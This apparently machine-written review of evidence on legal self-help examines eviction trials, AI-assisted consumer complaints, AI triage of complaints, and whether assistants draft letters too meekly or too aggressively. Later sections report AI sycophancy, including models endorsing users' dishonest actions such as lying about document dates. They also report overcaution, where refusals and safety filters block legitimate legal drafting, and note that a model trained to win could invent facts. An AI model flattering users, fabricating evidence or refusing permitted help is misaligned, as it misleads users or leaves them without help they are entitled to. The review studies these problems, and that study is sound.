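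Steinberg (2011), *In Pursuit of Justice?*, found a similar pattern in 421 eviction cases, nearly all filed in San Mateo County, California, in the summer of 2009. Ninety-six tenants had received limited help from the local legal-aid society. A lawyer interviewed each of them, often for an hour or more, looked for mistakes in the landlord's papers and wrote the tenant's response, which the tenant signed and filed. About half of these tenants also had a lawyer negotiate for them once, at a settlement conference. Another 305 tenants had no legal help, and 20 had full representation from a Stanford law school clinic.

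The lawyers' drafting improved the documents. Tenants with limited help were much less likely to lose by default and much more likely to raise a legally valid defence. But they lost their homes as often as tenants with no help, had as little time to move out, and paid their landlords as often and in similar amounts. Tenants who also got help with negotiation did no better than those who got only drafting help. Tenants who raised no valid defence did as well as those who set out good defences in perfectly drafted papers.

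More than 125 tenants in the study asked for a jury trial in time, but the court held no jury trials. The court reported that the tenants who continued to contest their cases had all "voluntarily waived" their right to a jury, though there was often no record of when or why. None of the fully represented tenants gave up that right, and all of them resolved their cases before trial, typically through a settlement or a favourable ruling. Demanding a jury seems to have helped mainly tenants who could keep insisting on one.

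Steinberg's tenants chose whether to seek help, so the comparison is less reliable than a randomised trial. Tenants may have gone to the legal-aid society because they couldn't see a defence. If so, good drafting might have raised the results of weaker cases to the average. The results for full representation come from only 20 tenants. The Stanford clinic could choose its cases, and for a time it took none about unpaid rent. Steinberg had also worked there as a supervising lawyer.

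Steinberg describes an older evaluation that supports the same conclusion. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared 50 tenants who had advice from lawyers at a courthouse self-help centre with 50 who had none. Among tenants who settled, those with advice got no better terms. Only about one in five of them had been able to raise a defence of their own, such as the poor condition of the home, so the lawyers may have had few arguments to offer them.

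These results are discouraging for an assistant that writes documents, and they give it reason to be careful about what it implies to users. A well-drafted response to an eviction lawsuit is worth having because it avoids an automatic loss. But a user who thinks the response can replace a lawyer may stop looking for one, and in both California and the District Court, the tenants who did well had a lawyer throughout.

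### What a lawyer has to bargain with

In a trial in Memphis, Tennessee, Caspi and Rafkin (2024, *Legal Assistance for Evictions*) randomly offered lawyers to 307 tenants facing eviction and compared them with 833 others. Tennessee law favours landlords, and tenants in the county have a lawyer in only 5% of eviction cases. Having a lawyer reduced the share of tenants with an eviction judgment after 180 days by 22.5 percentage points, from 61%. It also cut the average amount courts ordered tenants to pay by about half, or $1,196.

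For most of 2022, an emergency fund paid overdue rent for local tenants, and lawyers could help their clients get the money. The fund closed in January 2023, partway through the trial. While it was open, lawyers reduced the rate of judgments by about 37 percentage points. After it closed, the reduction was 8 points, which could easily have been due to chance. Lawyers could still delay a quick eviction, but most of the longer-term benefit disappeared.

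Tenants were not randomly assigned to come before or after the closure, so something else might have changed at the same time. Caspi and Rafkin looked for other changes and found none. They also found that lawyers raised the chance of receiving rental aid by about 24 percentage points while the fund was open. When they controlled for who received aid, the lawyers' apparent effect shrank by about two-thirds. In other research they cite, aid alone had only small effects on evictions, so tenants seem to have needed both the money and someone to make use of it.

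Caspi and Rafkin explain this with a simple model of bargaining. A landlord and tenant settle if both prefer a deal to continuing the court case. A lawyer who only negotiates better can win the tenant a larger share of the gain from a deal, but the same number of cases will settle. To reduce court judgments, the lawyer has to change what one side can get or expect, for example by finding money for the overdue rent.

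Firm wording in a letter can change the outcome if the landlord learns something new about his position from it, such as that the tenant knows the deadline and will sue. If the tenant owes three months' rent and has no defence, he learns nothing useful from a firmer tone. An assistant could do more for her by looking for rental aid and drafting a repayment offer she can keep to.

Tenants in Memphis valued lawyers far more than the effect on judgments would suggest. In a survey with real stakes, held after the fund had closed, they wanted $691 on average to give up the chance of a lawyer, although a lawyer cost only about $250 to $350. Asked why, 63% mentioned less stress and 56% mentioned help with negotiating out of court, while 39% thought a lawyer could fight the eviction in court. They were somewhat too optimistic about results, but not enough to explain why they valued lawyers so highly.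 People may reasonably want help that calms them down and explains what is happening, even if it doesn't change the result, so their satisfaction is a poor measure of whether the help improved the result.

Two other trials found no benefit in their main results. In Greiner and Pattanayak's trial with people claiming unemployment benefits, an offer of representation from a respected law school clinic had no statistically significant effect on whether claimants won, but it did delay their cases. One possible reason for the lack of benefit is that people who seek legal help are better organised than most and can manage a simple hearing themselves.

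The delay shows the risk of borrowing tactics from another kind of dispute. An eviction defendant gains from every extra week at home, but a person waiting for unemployment benefits needs the case to finish. The tenant with the missing deposit also needs her case to finish. She should set a reasonable deadline and then file her small claim, because a long exchange of forceful letters would mostly help the landlord.

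The second trial, by Jarvis and colleagues in 2020, found that legal help for tenants in California had no effect on eviction orders. *Equilibrium Effects of Eviction Protections* (Collinson, Humphries and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial as large enough to measure this precisely, so it is harder to dismiss than the small Massachusetts trial. Legal help in eviction cases doesn't work everywhere, and nobody has yet shown which conditions matter most.

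### When every tenant gets a lawyer

In 2017 New York City began offering free lawyers to tenants facing eviction, first in some ZIP codes and later in others. Cassidy and Currie found that having one of these lawyers reduced eviction orders by 32 percentage points and lengthened cases by almost three months. Seron and colleagues had found similar results in the same city using random assignment, whereas Cassidy and Currie relied on the programme's staggered start.

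Collinson and colleagues used advertisements from StreetEasy, a property website, to compare rents on either side of boundaries between ZIP codes that joined the programme at different times. Two years after the programme arrived, advertised rents were $22 to $38 a month (0.9% to 1.6%) higher than they would otherwise have been. The rise was larger in areas with more evictions. Landlords don't seem to have become choosier about tenants' credit histories or to have changed how well they maintained their buildings.

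The likely reason is that longer cases cost landlords money. A tenant may stay for months without paying, and the landlord also has legal fees. Future tenants, including those who never face eviction, then pay part of this through higher rents. Collinson and colleagues weigh the higher rents against the programme's benefits, including its value as insurance, since tenants usually face eviction just after losing income. They estimate a net loss of nearly $12 a month for each tenant household.

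The rent increase is better established than the net loss, which depends on a model of what tenants gain from having a lawyer. The programme would leave tenants better off on average if the benefits in court were more than twice as large as the model assumes, or if the rent increase were less than half as large. The model also leaves out some things tenants might care about, such as the relief that people in Memphis valued highly.

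These findings suggest that what helps one tenant may not help tenants as a group. If AI assistants made it easy for everyone to prolong an eviction case, landlords would probably pass on some of the cost through higher rents. The argument is weaker for deposits. Landlords who had to return all the money they owed might also raise rents, but tenants would see the higher rent before signing, whereas they can't tell in advance which landlords are likely to keep a deposit unlawfully.

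### Which kind of help does an AI assistant give?

An assistant that writes a document for the user to sign and send most resembles the lawyers in Steinberg's study, or those at the District Court clinic. It can't negotiate in the corridor, and it has no record of winning trials that might worry the landlord's lawyer. The large effects in New York, Memphis and the District Court came from people who had such advantages, so they are not evidence that a chatbot would have similar effects.

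The comparison may understate how much an assistant could help. Steinberg's tenants had one meeting with a lawyer and some brief advice by phone, and half of them later had help for a day. An assistant is available every evening to read the landlord's reply, explain a settlement offer before the tenant signs it and help her practise for a hearing. Continuous help with documents might work better than one good response at the start of a case, but none of these studies tested it.

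An AI assistant could already help with legal steps that have the same effect no matter who takes them. In Massachusetts, a tenant who sent discovery requests within a week of the landlord filing the case automatically postponed the trial by two weeks, whatever the landlord believed about the tenant. In the Housing Court records, a cluster of cases in the lawyer-for-the-day group ended on exactly day 24, the usual ten days plus the two-week delay. Filing an answer similarly avoids a default. An assistant with the right rules and dates could give tenants the same advantage, though a wrong date could lose them the case.

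Other steps depend on whether the user can follow through, so an assistant should check this before suggesting that someone demand a jury or threaten a lawsuit. The tenant with the missing deposit is better placed to follow through than most eviction defendants. Her threat to sue is believable because she can take the claim to a small claims hearing alone. The landlord can't bring a lawyer there either, and she has a statute and photographs to support her.

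The eviction studies may therefore be too pessimistic about claims like hers. In 60% of the Massachusetts Housing Court cases and 65% of Steinberg's, the landlord was suing over unpaid rent, and many of those tenants may have had no good defence. Help could make more difference when someone has a clear entitlement. Steinberg describes a 1997 Maryland study in which law students advised low-income people with family law problems. The people advised were most satisfied when their case was simple and they were clearly entitled to what they wanted, but the researchers did not measure results.

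A tenant who writes to her landlord about a deposit has less power over him than a court does, because he can ignore her letter. The Housing Court trial provides some evidence about disputes before a lawsuit. Just over half of the tenants had sought help when they had only a notice to leave, and the researchers hoped that lawyers would settle these disputes out of court. Landlords went on to sue about 50% of the tenants in this group who were offered full representation and 60% of the rest. The difference was not statistically significant, and the trial could have detected only a very large one.

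If a lawyer's involvement before a lawsuit has an effect that small, a letter from the tenant herself could easily have a smaller one. But the landlords in that trial wanted their property back and had a court procedure to get it. A landlord who can't justify keeping a tenant's $2,000 may give in much sooner.

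## Does the wording of a letter or complaint change the outcome?

In the eviction studies, a well-drafted document did little for tenants who had nobody to follow it up. A tenant who wants her deposit back starts with only a letter, so its wording may matter more. Research on negotiation and consumer complaints gives some idea of how much, but it includes no randomized comparison of how many deposits landlords return after friendly and firm letters.

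### Interests, rights and power

In *Getting Disputes Resolved* (1988), Ury, Brett and Goldberg described three ways to approach a dispute. Beyond Intractability's *Reprise* summarises the first two as reconciling the parties' interests, meaning their underlying desires or goals, and working out who is right by an independent standard, such as a law or a contract. The third is to use power, which *Strategic Use of Interests, Rights, and Power to Resolve Disputes* (Lytle, Brett and Shapiro, 1999) describes as trying to coerce the other side into concessions it would not otherwise make.

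The tenant would appeal to interests if she explained that she needs the $2,000 for her next flat and asked what was delaying the landlord. She would appeal to rights by citing the 21-day rule, and to power by threatening to turn his other tenants against him. Her plan to file a small claim combines rights and power, because a judge would decide who is right and the landlord would lose a morning in court either way.

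A tenant can write a conciliatory letter without negotiating over interests. In the friendly letter about the deposit, she hides her main interest by writing "no rush at all" and doesn't ask about the landlord's interests. She could explain why she needs the money, ask whether he disputes any of it and still cite the statute.

Lytle and her co-authors say that focusing on interests lets the parties learn about each other's priorities and common concerns, while focusing on rights is likely to end with a winner and a loser, or with a compromise that misses gains available to both. This is only a weak objection to the firm letter about the deposit. If the landlord owes the full $2,000, the correct result has a winner and a loser, and a compromise would leave the tenant short. She and the landlord also have little left to trade, because she has moved out.

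The objection is stronger when the two sides still need each other. A tenant with mould in her flat may want to renew the lease, and the landlord may want a reliable tenant who lets the builder in on a weekday. A patient who can't afford a correct hospital bill has no legal right to assert, but the hospital may prefer instalments to an unpaid debt. In both cases, a letter that only argued about who was right would miss an agreement that might suit both sides.

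### When both sides turn contentious

People tend to answer a demand with a demand. In *Breaking the Bonds of Reciprocity in Negotiation*, Brett, Shapiro and Lytle (1998) tested what happens when negotiators answer contentious messages in kind, and whether they can stop. Negotiations with a higher proportion of these exchanges tended to have more lopsided results, but negotiators could break the pattern with more than one kind of reply.

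This finding doesn't show that the person who raises a right first does worse, because a lopsided result may favour either side. It is also a correlation, and a much stronger case on one side might produce both angrier exchanges and a one-sided ending. The same researchers also gave advice on when and how to use rights and power effectively, so they evidently didn't think negotiators should avoid them.

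A letter differs from a negotiation because the other side may never reply. If the landlord ignores the tenant, her problem is his silence rather than a spiral of insults. If he writes back that she is a liar who ruined his carpet, an assistant could help her reply without insulting him back. She might attach the photographs of the carpet, ask for his evidence and repeat her deadline for payment.

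Disputes between eBay buyers and sellers resemble the deposit dispute more closely, because the parties are usually strangers who argue in writing over a modest sum and don't expect to deal with each other again. *Sticks and Stones* (Brett, Olekalns and colleagues, 2007) analysed the language of several hundred such disputes on an online resolution service. Disputes were less likely to settle when the person who filed the complaint expressed negative emotions or gave orders, and more likely when that person explained what had caused the problem.

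This finding supports the usual advice to leave out sarcasm and insults, and gives some reason to phrase a demand as a request with a deadline rather than as an order. But the researchers did not assign the wording at random, and people probably write more angrily when the other side has behaved badly. Settling is also a poor measure of success for someone with a good claim, because a buyer who accepts a quarter of what she is owed still counts as having settled. An eBay seller also has a public rating to protect, unlike most landlords.

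Anger may work less well for the weaker party. *Power and Emotion in Negotiation* (Van Kleef et al., 2006) reports experiments in which people with little power conceded more to an angry opponent than to a happy one, while people with more power were largely unaffected. An insurer's claims office has little to fear from one angry customer. A landlord with one flat, no records and a missed deadline may be easier to frighten, but a tenant can do that just as well by stating the law calmly. The participants had no home or job at stake, so the experiments probably leave out the risk of retaliation.

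### AI-written complaints about financial companies

The largest study of wording and results is Shin, Kim and Shin's *The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026). The researchers used complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), an American federal agency. Companies must respond to these complaints, and the CFPB publishes the customer's account if the customer agrees. It also publishes whether the company closed the case with money, other relief such as a corrected record, or only an explanation. The researchers counted both money and other relief as success.

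The study applied a commercial AI detector to 1,134,512 complaints from March 2015 to March 2024. It labelled a complaint "Likely-AI" if the detector gave at least a 99% probability that AI had helped to write it, and "Likely-Human" if the probability was 5% or less. The Likely-AI share was close to zero before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and reached 9.8% by March 2024. The near-zero share before ChatGPT suggests that the detector rarely misclassified human writing as AI at this threshold.

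The comparison of outcomes covers only the 244,407 complaints filed after ChatGPT's release and labeled Likely-AI or Likely-Human. Companies gave relief in 49.3% of the Likely-AI cases and 39.9% of the Likely-Human ones. This gap of 9.4 percentage points doesn't establish AI's effect, because the people who used AI may have had different problems or skills from those who didn't.

To deal with this, Shin and colleagues used instrumental variables, which are factors that make people more or less likely to use AI but affect their result in no other way. If complaints from places with more of such a factor also succeed more often, AI use should be the reason. Their two instruments were the share of a ZIP code's households with internet access and the share of its residents who speak a language other than English at home. Internet access makes AI easier to use, and speaking another language at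 home makes help with written English more valuable. Both measures came from census data for 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

The calculation uses two models. The first uses the instruments to predict how likely each complaint is to be AI-written. The difference between that prediction and the detector's result, called the residual, represents unmeasured reasons why the person used AI. The second model estimates the chance of relief based on AI use and includes the residual to account for those reasons. Both models also control for the month, the state, the financial product, the type of problem, and the area's income, education and employment. The second also controls for a numerical summary of the complaint's subject.

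One analysis found that AI use raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9). Another compared areas that took up AI with areas that never did, before and after ChatGPT's release, and found an increase of 5.7 points.

Shin and colleagues interpret the residual's negative effect as a sign that people who would otherwise do worse were more likely to use AI. They conclude that AI may act as an "equalizer". Even if they are right about who uses AI, this does not show that those people gain more from it than others would.

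### What could be wrong with the 6.9 points

The instruments are invalid if they affect relief in some other way. For example, areas where many people speak another language might have different banks or different kinds of dispute. Shin and colleagues checked this with 624,588 complaints from January 2017 to October 2022, when hardly anyone could have used such a tool. Neither instrument had a statistically significant relationship with relief in those years.

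This test is sensible, but it is too weak to rule out a direct effect of language on relief. Suppose AI wrote 5% of complaints in an area where 10% of residents speak another language at home. The first-stage figures imply that AI would write about 5.75% in an otherwise identical area where 60% do. If AI raises the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points, the extra AI use would raise the second area's relief rate by about 0.05 points. The earlier data are uncertain enough to allow a direct effect of language of roughly half a point, ten times as large.

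An estimate based only on such small differences between areas would also be far less precise than the reported 6.9 points. Most of the reported precision probably comes from comparing individual complaints and from the model's assumptions about who uses AI. The estimate therefore looks more like a carefully adjusted correlation than the result of a natural experiment.

The main models also leave out which company the customer complained about, which seems to matter a great deal. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) analysed 176,942 CFPB complaints about current and savings accounts, of which 14.9% ended with money for the customer. The company was the strongest predictor of how a complaint ended, well ahead of the type of problem. Bank of America usually paid in between 30% and 50% of cases, while Capital One generally paid in under 15% and later in under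 5%. If AI users complained more often about companies that pay more often, AI would seem to help even if it had no effect.

AI may also prompt complaints from people who would not otherwise have complained, and Shin and colleagues acknowledge that their records can't rule this out. If these people have unusually strong claims, the AI group would do better for reasons unrelated to writing. Their claims could equally be weak, and then the study would understate the benefit.

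AI can also change what a complaint contains. A customer who writes "they charged me twice and won't help" may get back a draft that asks for a refund of a particular fee and names the relevant law. The numerical summary of each complaint captures its general meaning but could easily miss one added date or legal reference. The records alone therefore can't separate the effect of better presentation from the effect of better content.

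### The presentation effect

Shin and colleagues ran three experiments to separate the two. Participants imagined that they handled complaints for a financial company. They read real complaints, some of which ChatGPT had edited to improve one feature of the writing, and rated how likely they would be to offer money from 1 to 7. They did not know which complaints ChatGPT had edited.

| Experiment | Participants | What ChatGPT improved | Rise in rating |
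|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 301 people from an online panel | Clarity, coherence or professionalism | 0.31 |
| 2 | 303 graduates who had worked in finance | The same | 0.32 |
| 3 | 406 people who had worked in finance | Clarity, with length kept about the same | 0.17 |

The edited complaints did better in all three experiments. Shin and colleagues call this the "presentation effect", the gain from changing how a complaint reads without changing its facts. The gain was smaller in the third experiment. People may have partly responded to length in the first two, where the edited complaints were longer. But the third experiment also used different complaints and tested only clarity, so this explanation is uncertain.

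A pilot study helps show how big these effects are. Its 216 participants rated old complaints whose results the researchers already knew. Complaints that had won money from the company averaged 4.75, and the rest averaged 4.20. Editing moved the ratings by between about a third and a little over half of that gap. That is sizeable, though participants could not look up the customer's account and were not giving away an employer's money.

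None of this shows that assertive wording gets better results. In another pilot, 212 people said they would most want AI to improve a complaint's clarity, coherence and professionalism, and cared less about assertiveness and politeness. Shin and colleagues built the experiments around those first three features, so they never tested a firmer version against a softer one.

The experiments also don't show which of clarity, coherence and professionalism matters most, because when ChatGPT edited a complaint for any one of them, readers found it better on all three. Edits for professionalism had the largest estimated effect in the first experiment, at 0.38, compared with 0.26 for clarity, but the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily. A firm demand and a polite question about a fee can both have a professional tone.

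A bank also has to respond to a complaint sent through the CFPB, its staff handle complaints all day, and a federal agency can see what they decide. By contrast, the tenant's landlord may be a retired man with one flat who has never heard of the rule, and nobody makes him answer. Clear writing could help more with a reader who doesn't know the law, but only if he opens the letter. An appeal to an insurer or a complaint to a hospital's billing office is probably closer to a CFPB complaint than to the tenant's letter.

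The gain may also shrink as more people use AI. If a polished complaint stands out because most others are confusing, it will stand out less when nearly all are polished. Shin and colleagues warn that companies might start to discount complaints that look AI-written, which would most hurt the customers who most need the help. Their data stop in March 2024, so they could not see whether this has happened.

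### When an AI system reads the complaint

Companies increasingly use language models to sort and resolve complaints, so a model may read a complaint before any person does. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, tested how writing style affects the output of three AI systems. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and money. The third system, Jev, gave a probability for each of these outcomes.

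Priest took 1,000 CFPB complaints that the earlier, exploratory work had not used. Two language models, instructed to keep every fact, rewrote each complaint in 36 styles meant to resemble writers who differed in age, education, social class and whether they lived in a city, a suburb or the country. Styles meant to sound older, college-educated or higher in social class got slightly better remedies, but how often a system awarded money never differed between groups by more than half a percentage point. When Priest added 2,000 complaints from the exploratory stage, the largest gap was 0.84 points, between high and low social class.

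Changing the facts had far larger effects than changing the style. For 200 of the complaints, Priest had a model add that the bank had made a specific error, that the error had cost the customer a specific sum and that the customer had a document to prove it. In another version, the problem was the customer's own mistake or something they had clearly agreed to. The difference between these two versions was 49 times the largest style gap for GPT-4o-mini, 75 times for Jev and 387 times for GPT-5-mini. GPT-4o-mini awarded money 91.5 percentage points more often when the complaint had the stronger facts.

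These ratios compare nearly the largest possible change in the facts with fairly mild changes in style, so a single extra date or receipt would not matter 49 times as much as tone. The edits to the facts also changed the style a little, making the weaker versions seem less confident and less coherent. And the systems had only the customer's word for what happened, whereas a bank can check its records. A bank may give much less weight to a document the customer claims to have but can't produce.

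Wording can change the outcome for an individual even though Priest's average effects are small. Two versions of the same complaint in different styles got different decisions about money in 3.8% of comparisons for GPT-4o-mini, 6.3% for GPT-5-mini and about 3% for Jev. GPT-4o-mini awarded money to only 8.6% of versions, so when one version won money, a randomly chosen version in another style would have missed out about 22% of the time.

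The writer can't do much to exploit this, because little of the variation followed any consistent style. Most of it depended on which model did the rewriting and how it happened to phrase a particular version. Some rewrites also altered facts, but disagreements were almost as common after Priest removed the versions that two AI checkers had flagged for this. An assistant can't predict which wording will succeed, but it could tell a user whose complaint got a quick automated refusal that asking for human review may be worthwhile, since the first answer was partly luck.

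Priest's audit and the experiments by Shin and colleagues are easy to reconcile. Shin and colleagues had people read customers' own drafts and edited versions of them. Priest had language models read versions written by other models, most of which were presumably clear. Confusing wording may hurt a complaint a lot, while one clear version does about as well on average as another. Neither study deliberately varied assertiveness. Priest measured how confident and polite each text sounded, but only as part of a broader set of features covering vocabulary, grammar and tone.

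Priest also tried rewriting complaints into one plain, polite style before the systems decided them, which is roughly what many people ask a chatbot to do. This removed most of GPT-4o-mini's gaps by education and social class, but it reversed two of Jev's gaps and did not make decisions clearly more consistent. The rewritten complaints were more formal and less emotional, which could hurt a patient who needs the hospital to understand that a bill has left her unable to buy food. An assistant can remove the anger from her complaint and still state that hardship as a fact.

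Rewriting can also change the facts. In 6.5% of the texts in the plain style, at least one of the two AI checkers flagged a change that could affect the remedy. The checkers often disagreed about other rewrites, so the true rate is uncertain. The user should still compare the amounts and dates with her own records before sending anything. She should also check that the draft sounds as certain as she is, because "the bank may have charged me twice" and "the bank charged me twice" are different claims.

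### What the letter needs first

An assistant should get the content right before adjusting the tone. The tenant's rights-assertive letter already gives the main facts, but it should also mention her photographs and offer to send them. The landlord can use them to check her account, and a judge would want to see them too. For an insurance appeal, the equivalent might be the denial letter, the reason it gives and a doctor's note answering that reason.

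The letter should then say why those facts entitle her to the money. Neither complaint study isolated the effect of naming a law, so the reason to cite section 1950.5 is still that the landlord may learn something from it. An assistant that isn't sure which rule applies should look it up or leave out the citation, because a wrong one gives a knowledgeable reader a reason to dismiss the rest of the letter.

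She also needs to ask for something specific. If she writes "Please send the full $2,000 by 15 October" rather than "I hope we can sort this out", the landlord knows what would end the dispute. The studies offer little direct evidence on this either. Wang and colleagues found that the number and size of the dollar amounts in a complaint helped to predict whether the customer got money, as did words such as "fee" and "charge". But this may only reflect the kinds of problem that banks refund, such as overdraft fees, so adding more figures might not help.

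Facts have such a large effect on outcomes that a model trained only to win could learn to invent them. Priest's strengthened complaints did well because they described an error and a document, and a dishonest draft could do the same. To strengthen a letter honestly, an assistant has to ask the user whether she has evidence such as a receipt, a dated photograph or the landlord's earlier messages. If she says the flat was spotless but has no photographs, the assistant can write that she left it clean but should not claim that she can prove it.

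## Do today's assistants lean towards peace or towards a fight?

An assistant that drafts a letter can soften a strong claim, as the "no rush at all" letter does with the missing deposit, or inflate a weak one. Suppose another California tenant left burns in the carpet, and after 15 days her landlord sent an itemised statement and the rest of her deposit. If she tells the assistant that he robbed her and it drafts a demand for $6,000 for bad faith, it has given her a threat she probably can't carry out.

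Both letters could be perfectly polite, so a count of friendly or hostile words would miss either error.

No study seems to have measured how often assistants are too conciliatory or too combative in disputes with landlords, insurers, employers or hospitals. Researchers would have to give models claims of known strength, ask for a letter without specifying its tone, and compare the letter's demands with the strength of the claim. The nearest evidence comes from studies of office emails, relationship advice, simulated legal interviews and pay negotiations.

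### Emails from the HR department

*Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (Nguyen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents a game in which the player is a human-resources officer who has to settle awkward problems by email. In one of its five scenarios, a valued new engineer asks for a private office, which only managers get, and the player must refuse without dampening his enthusiasm. OpenAI's GPT-4o plays the recipients and decides whether each email achieved its goal.

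The study analysed more than 600 emails written by people and by language models. Another model scored each email from 1 to 7 for formality and for empathy, defined as effort to understand the recipient's concern and help with it. Model-written emails mostly scored high on both, while human emails varied widely. When models rewrote people's emails, they moved them towards the same style, with the biggest changes to the emails that started furthest from it.

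A user who pastes in a blunt complaint and asks for improvements may well get back something softer. But formality doesn't weaken a demand letter, and while an HR officer who wants to keep an employee happy should sound empathetic, a tenant isn't trying to help her landlord with his concerns. Her letter should probably be formal and fairly low in empathy as Nguyen and colleagues define it, and few people or models in their game wrote emails like that. The researchers suggest that models don't naturally write unempathetic emails, and that people may lack the skill to be both uncompromising and professional.

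Asking for a harder tone did not always work either. The researchers told Qwen 3 30B, a fairly small model, to rewrite model-written emails to score 1 out of 7 on both scales, and it failed until they showed it examples written by people. Larger models may manage this easily. Nguyen and colleagues add that a customer complaining to a very bureaucratic company may need strong wording to get through at all.

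The models' style did well in the game. The judge, GPT-4o, passed 23.5% of people's attempts, compared with 48% and 54% for the two best models. Because the judge was a language model, this is weak evidence of how a landlord would react. When the researchers compared ten judge models, the stronger ones favoured more tactful emails. In the private-office scenario, the tactful emails still refused the request but emphasized the benefits of the open-plan office, while less tactful refusals offered consolations such as noise-cancelling headphones.

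### Advice to talk it over

When people ask about their relationships, models are less likely than human advisers to recommend a decisive step. For *Recognition Without Authorization*, van Nuenen (2026) gave the text of 11,565 posts from Reddit's r/relationship_advice forum to each of four inexpensive models from Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, without asking for any particular kind of advice. Van Nuenen then compared each reply with the top-voted human comment by counting certain words and phrases. One measure, the "leave ratio", is higher when a text has more language about leaving the partner and less about staying.

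| Measure | Top human comments | The four models |
|---|---|---|
| Leave ratio, all posts | 0.58 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| Leave ratio, 891 posts that all four models had classed as harmful situations | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Leave ratio, 153 posts where at least 70% of human comments favoured leaving | 0.87 | 0.34 to 0.57 |
| Phrases that support acting, compared with phrases that validate feelings | 5 to 1 | About 1 to 4 |

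In one post, the writer said her partner tracked her location and restricted her friendships. The top comment began, "This is textbook abuse. Leave." A model's reply included a question about whether she had tried talking openly with him about how his behaviour made her feel.

The gap remained on the 891 posts that the models themselves had sorted under harm, so a failure to detect the problem doesn't fully explain it. The legal equivalent would be an assistant that detects that the 21-day deadline has passed and still suggests a friendly call to ask about the delay.

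The models gave firmer advice in clearer cases, but from a much lower starting point than human advisers. On the 153 clearest posts, the human leave ratio was 50% higher than on posts in general, and the models' ratios were 40% to 70% higher. These figures don't quite support Van Nuenen's argument that the models' caution does not respond to how clear a case is, which rests on the gap with human advisers being widest on those posts. Van Nuenen also picked the 153 posts because so many commenters favoured leaving, so some of the high human ratio comes from the selection.

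The human advice on these posts isn't a standard of correctness. Reddit's voting rewards certainty, the commenters hear only one side of the story, and van Nuenen describes the forum's advice as more extreme than what friends ordinarily give. The posts also concern personal relationships, and leaving a partner is a much bigger step than sending a letter, so more caution may be reasonable there.

The caution is partly a default that a user can change. When van Nuenen told the models to answer 500 posts as a commenter on the forum would, the gap in advice to leave shrank by 38%. The models also differed a good deal. DeepSeek's model told one woman to "RUN" from a boyfriend who expected her to cook, clean and commute 70 miles to his flat. OpenAI's model answered the same post with an analysis in seven numbered parts and invited her to reflect.

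### The little evidence from housing

*Logical Lease Litigation* (2025), a paper about software for New York rental law, reports a test in which ChatGPT and Google's Gemini both seemed to favour the landlord in most cases and reached the wrong conclusion in three out of ten. In one of these, the tenant lived in a rent-stabilised flat and belonged to a protected group, so the law was clearly on the tenant's side. The test was tiny, used models that are now old, and was meant to show that the paper's own system was better. Still, an assistant that misreads the law in the landlord's favour will weaken the tenant's letter whatever tone it uses.

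People who check AI systems for safety can also mark down a firm answer. *Who judges the judges?* (2026), which proposes a way to monitor AI models for compliance, includes a test question from someone in France whose landlord has kept a deposit for three months. The sample answer cites the statute and suggests a registered letter, then a conciliation commission or a court. It gets half marks, partly because it doesn't suggest seeing a lawyer or tenants' association before "potentially irreversible legal proceedings". That advice is sensible before a lawsuit, but it is strange to require it before a letter. This single example doesn't show how common such scoring is.

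Assistants can write firmly when users want it. Owens and colleagues studied 153 Reddit accounts of AI legal help, and 118 of them involved drafting documents, including demand letters and complaints to regulators. Several people said the main thing they got from the AI was the structure and tone of a professionally worded letter. But nearly one in five accounts mentioned a refusal or a safety filter getting in the way. The sample may also underrepresent mild drafts, because people who are content with a mild email have little reason to post about it.

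### Taking the user's side

The evidence for inflated claims comes mostly from research on sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how often 11 models endorsed something the user had done or planned to do. On ordinary requests for advice, the models did so on average 48% more often than human advisers.

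The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest actions, which included lying about when documents were sent. An assistant that endorsed such a lie in an insurance dispute could seriously harm the user.

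Three experiments with 2,405 people tested how this agreement affects people. Participants received replies that either endorsed or disapproved of their side of a personal conflict. In two experiments, they imagined themselves in a conflict where most people thought they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a model over eight turns.

In these live chats, people whose model agreed with them rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than people whose model disapproved. They were also about half a point less willing to make amends, for example by apologising. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, at 1.5 to 2 points for being right and 1 to 1.5 points for making amends. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared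 with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

Whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like made no detectable difference to these judgments. An assistant could therefore sound calm and neutral and still leave a user too sure of a bad claim. Users are unlikely to notice, since they rated the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality.

The experiments had no neutral reply for comparison, so they can't show how much of the difference came from agreement making people surer and how much from criticism making them less sure. They also dealt with personal conflicts, where an apology can help. The tenant with the missing deposit has nothing to apologise for, and a driver who admits fault in a letter to an insurer may weaken a good claim. An assistant isn't wrong to agree with a user who is right, but agreement could leave the tenant with the burned carpet surer of her $6,000 and less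 willing to accept a fair deduction.

Newer models may flatter less. Anthropic, which makes Claude, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and picked out those where people wanted personal guidance. It found sycophancy in 9% of these overall and in 25% of those about relationships (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic also says that Claude Opus 4.7 showed half as much sycophancy in relationship guidance as the previous version, and that it improved in other areas. But Anthropic was measuring its own product. Its classifier looked for things like a failure to push back or speak frankly, so it probably would not have counted a needlessly meek letter to a landlord.

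### Clients who are wrong about their own case

In *DLawBench*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found similar behaviour in simulated legal interviews. They turned 461 Chinese and American court decisions into cases where a model plays the lawyer, questions a simulated client for up to ten turns and then writes a memo. The client knows only their own version of events. A panel of language models, which also has the court's findings, marks the work. On about two-thirds of the facts in each case, the client's belief was incomplete or wrong in a way that mattered to the law or the evidence.

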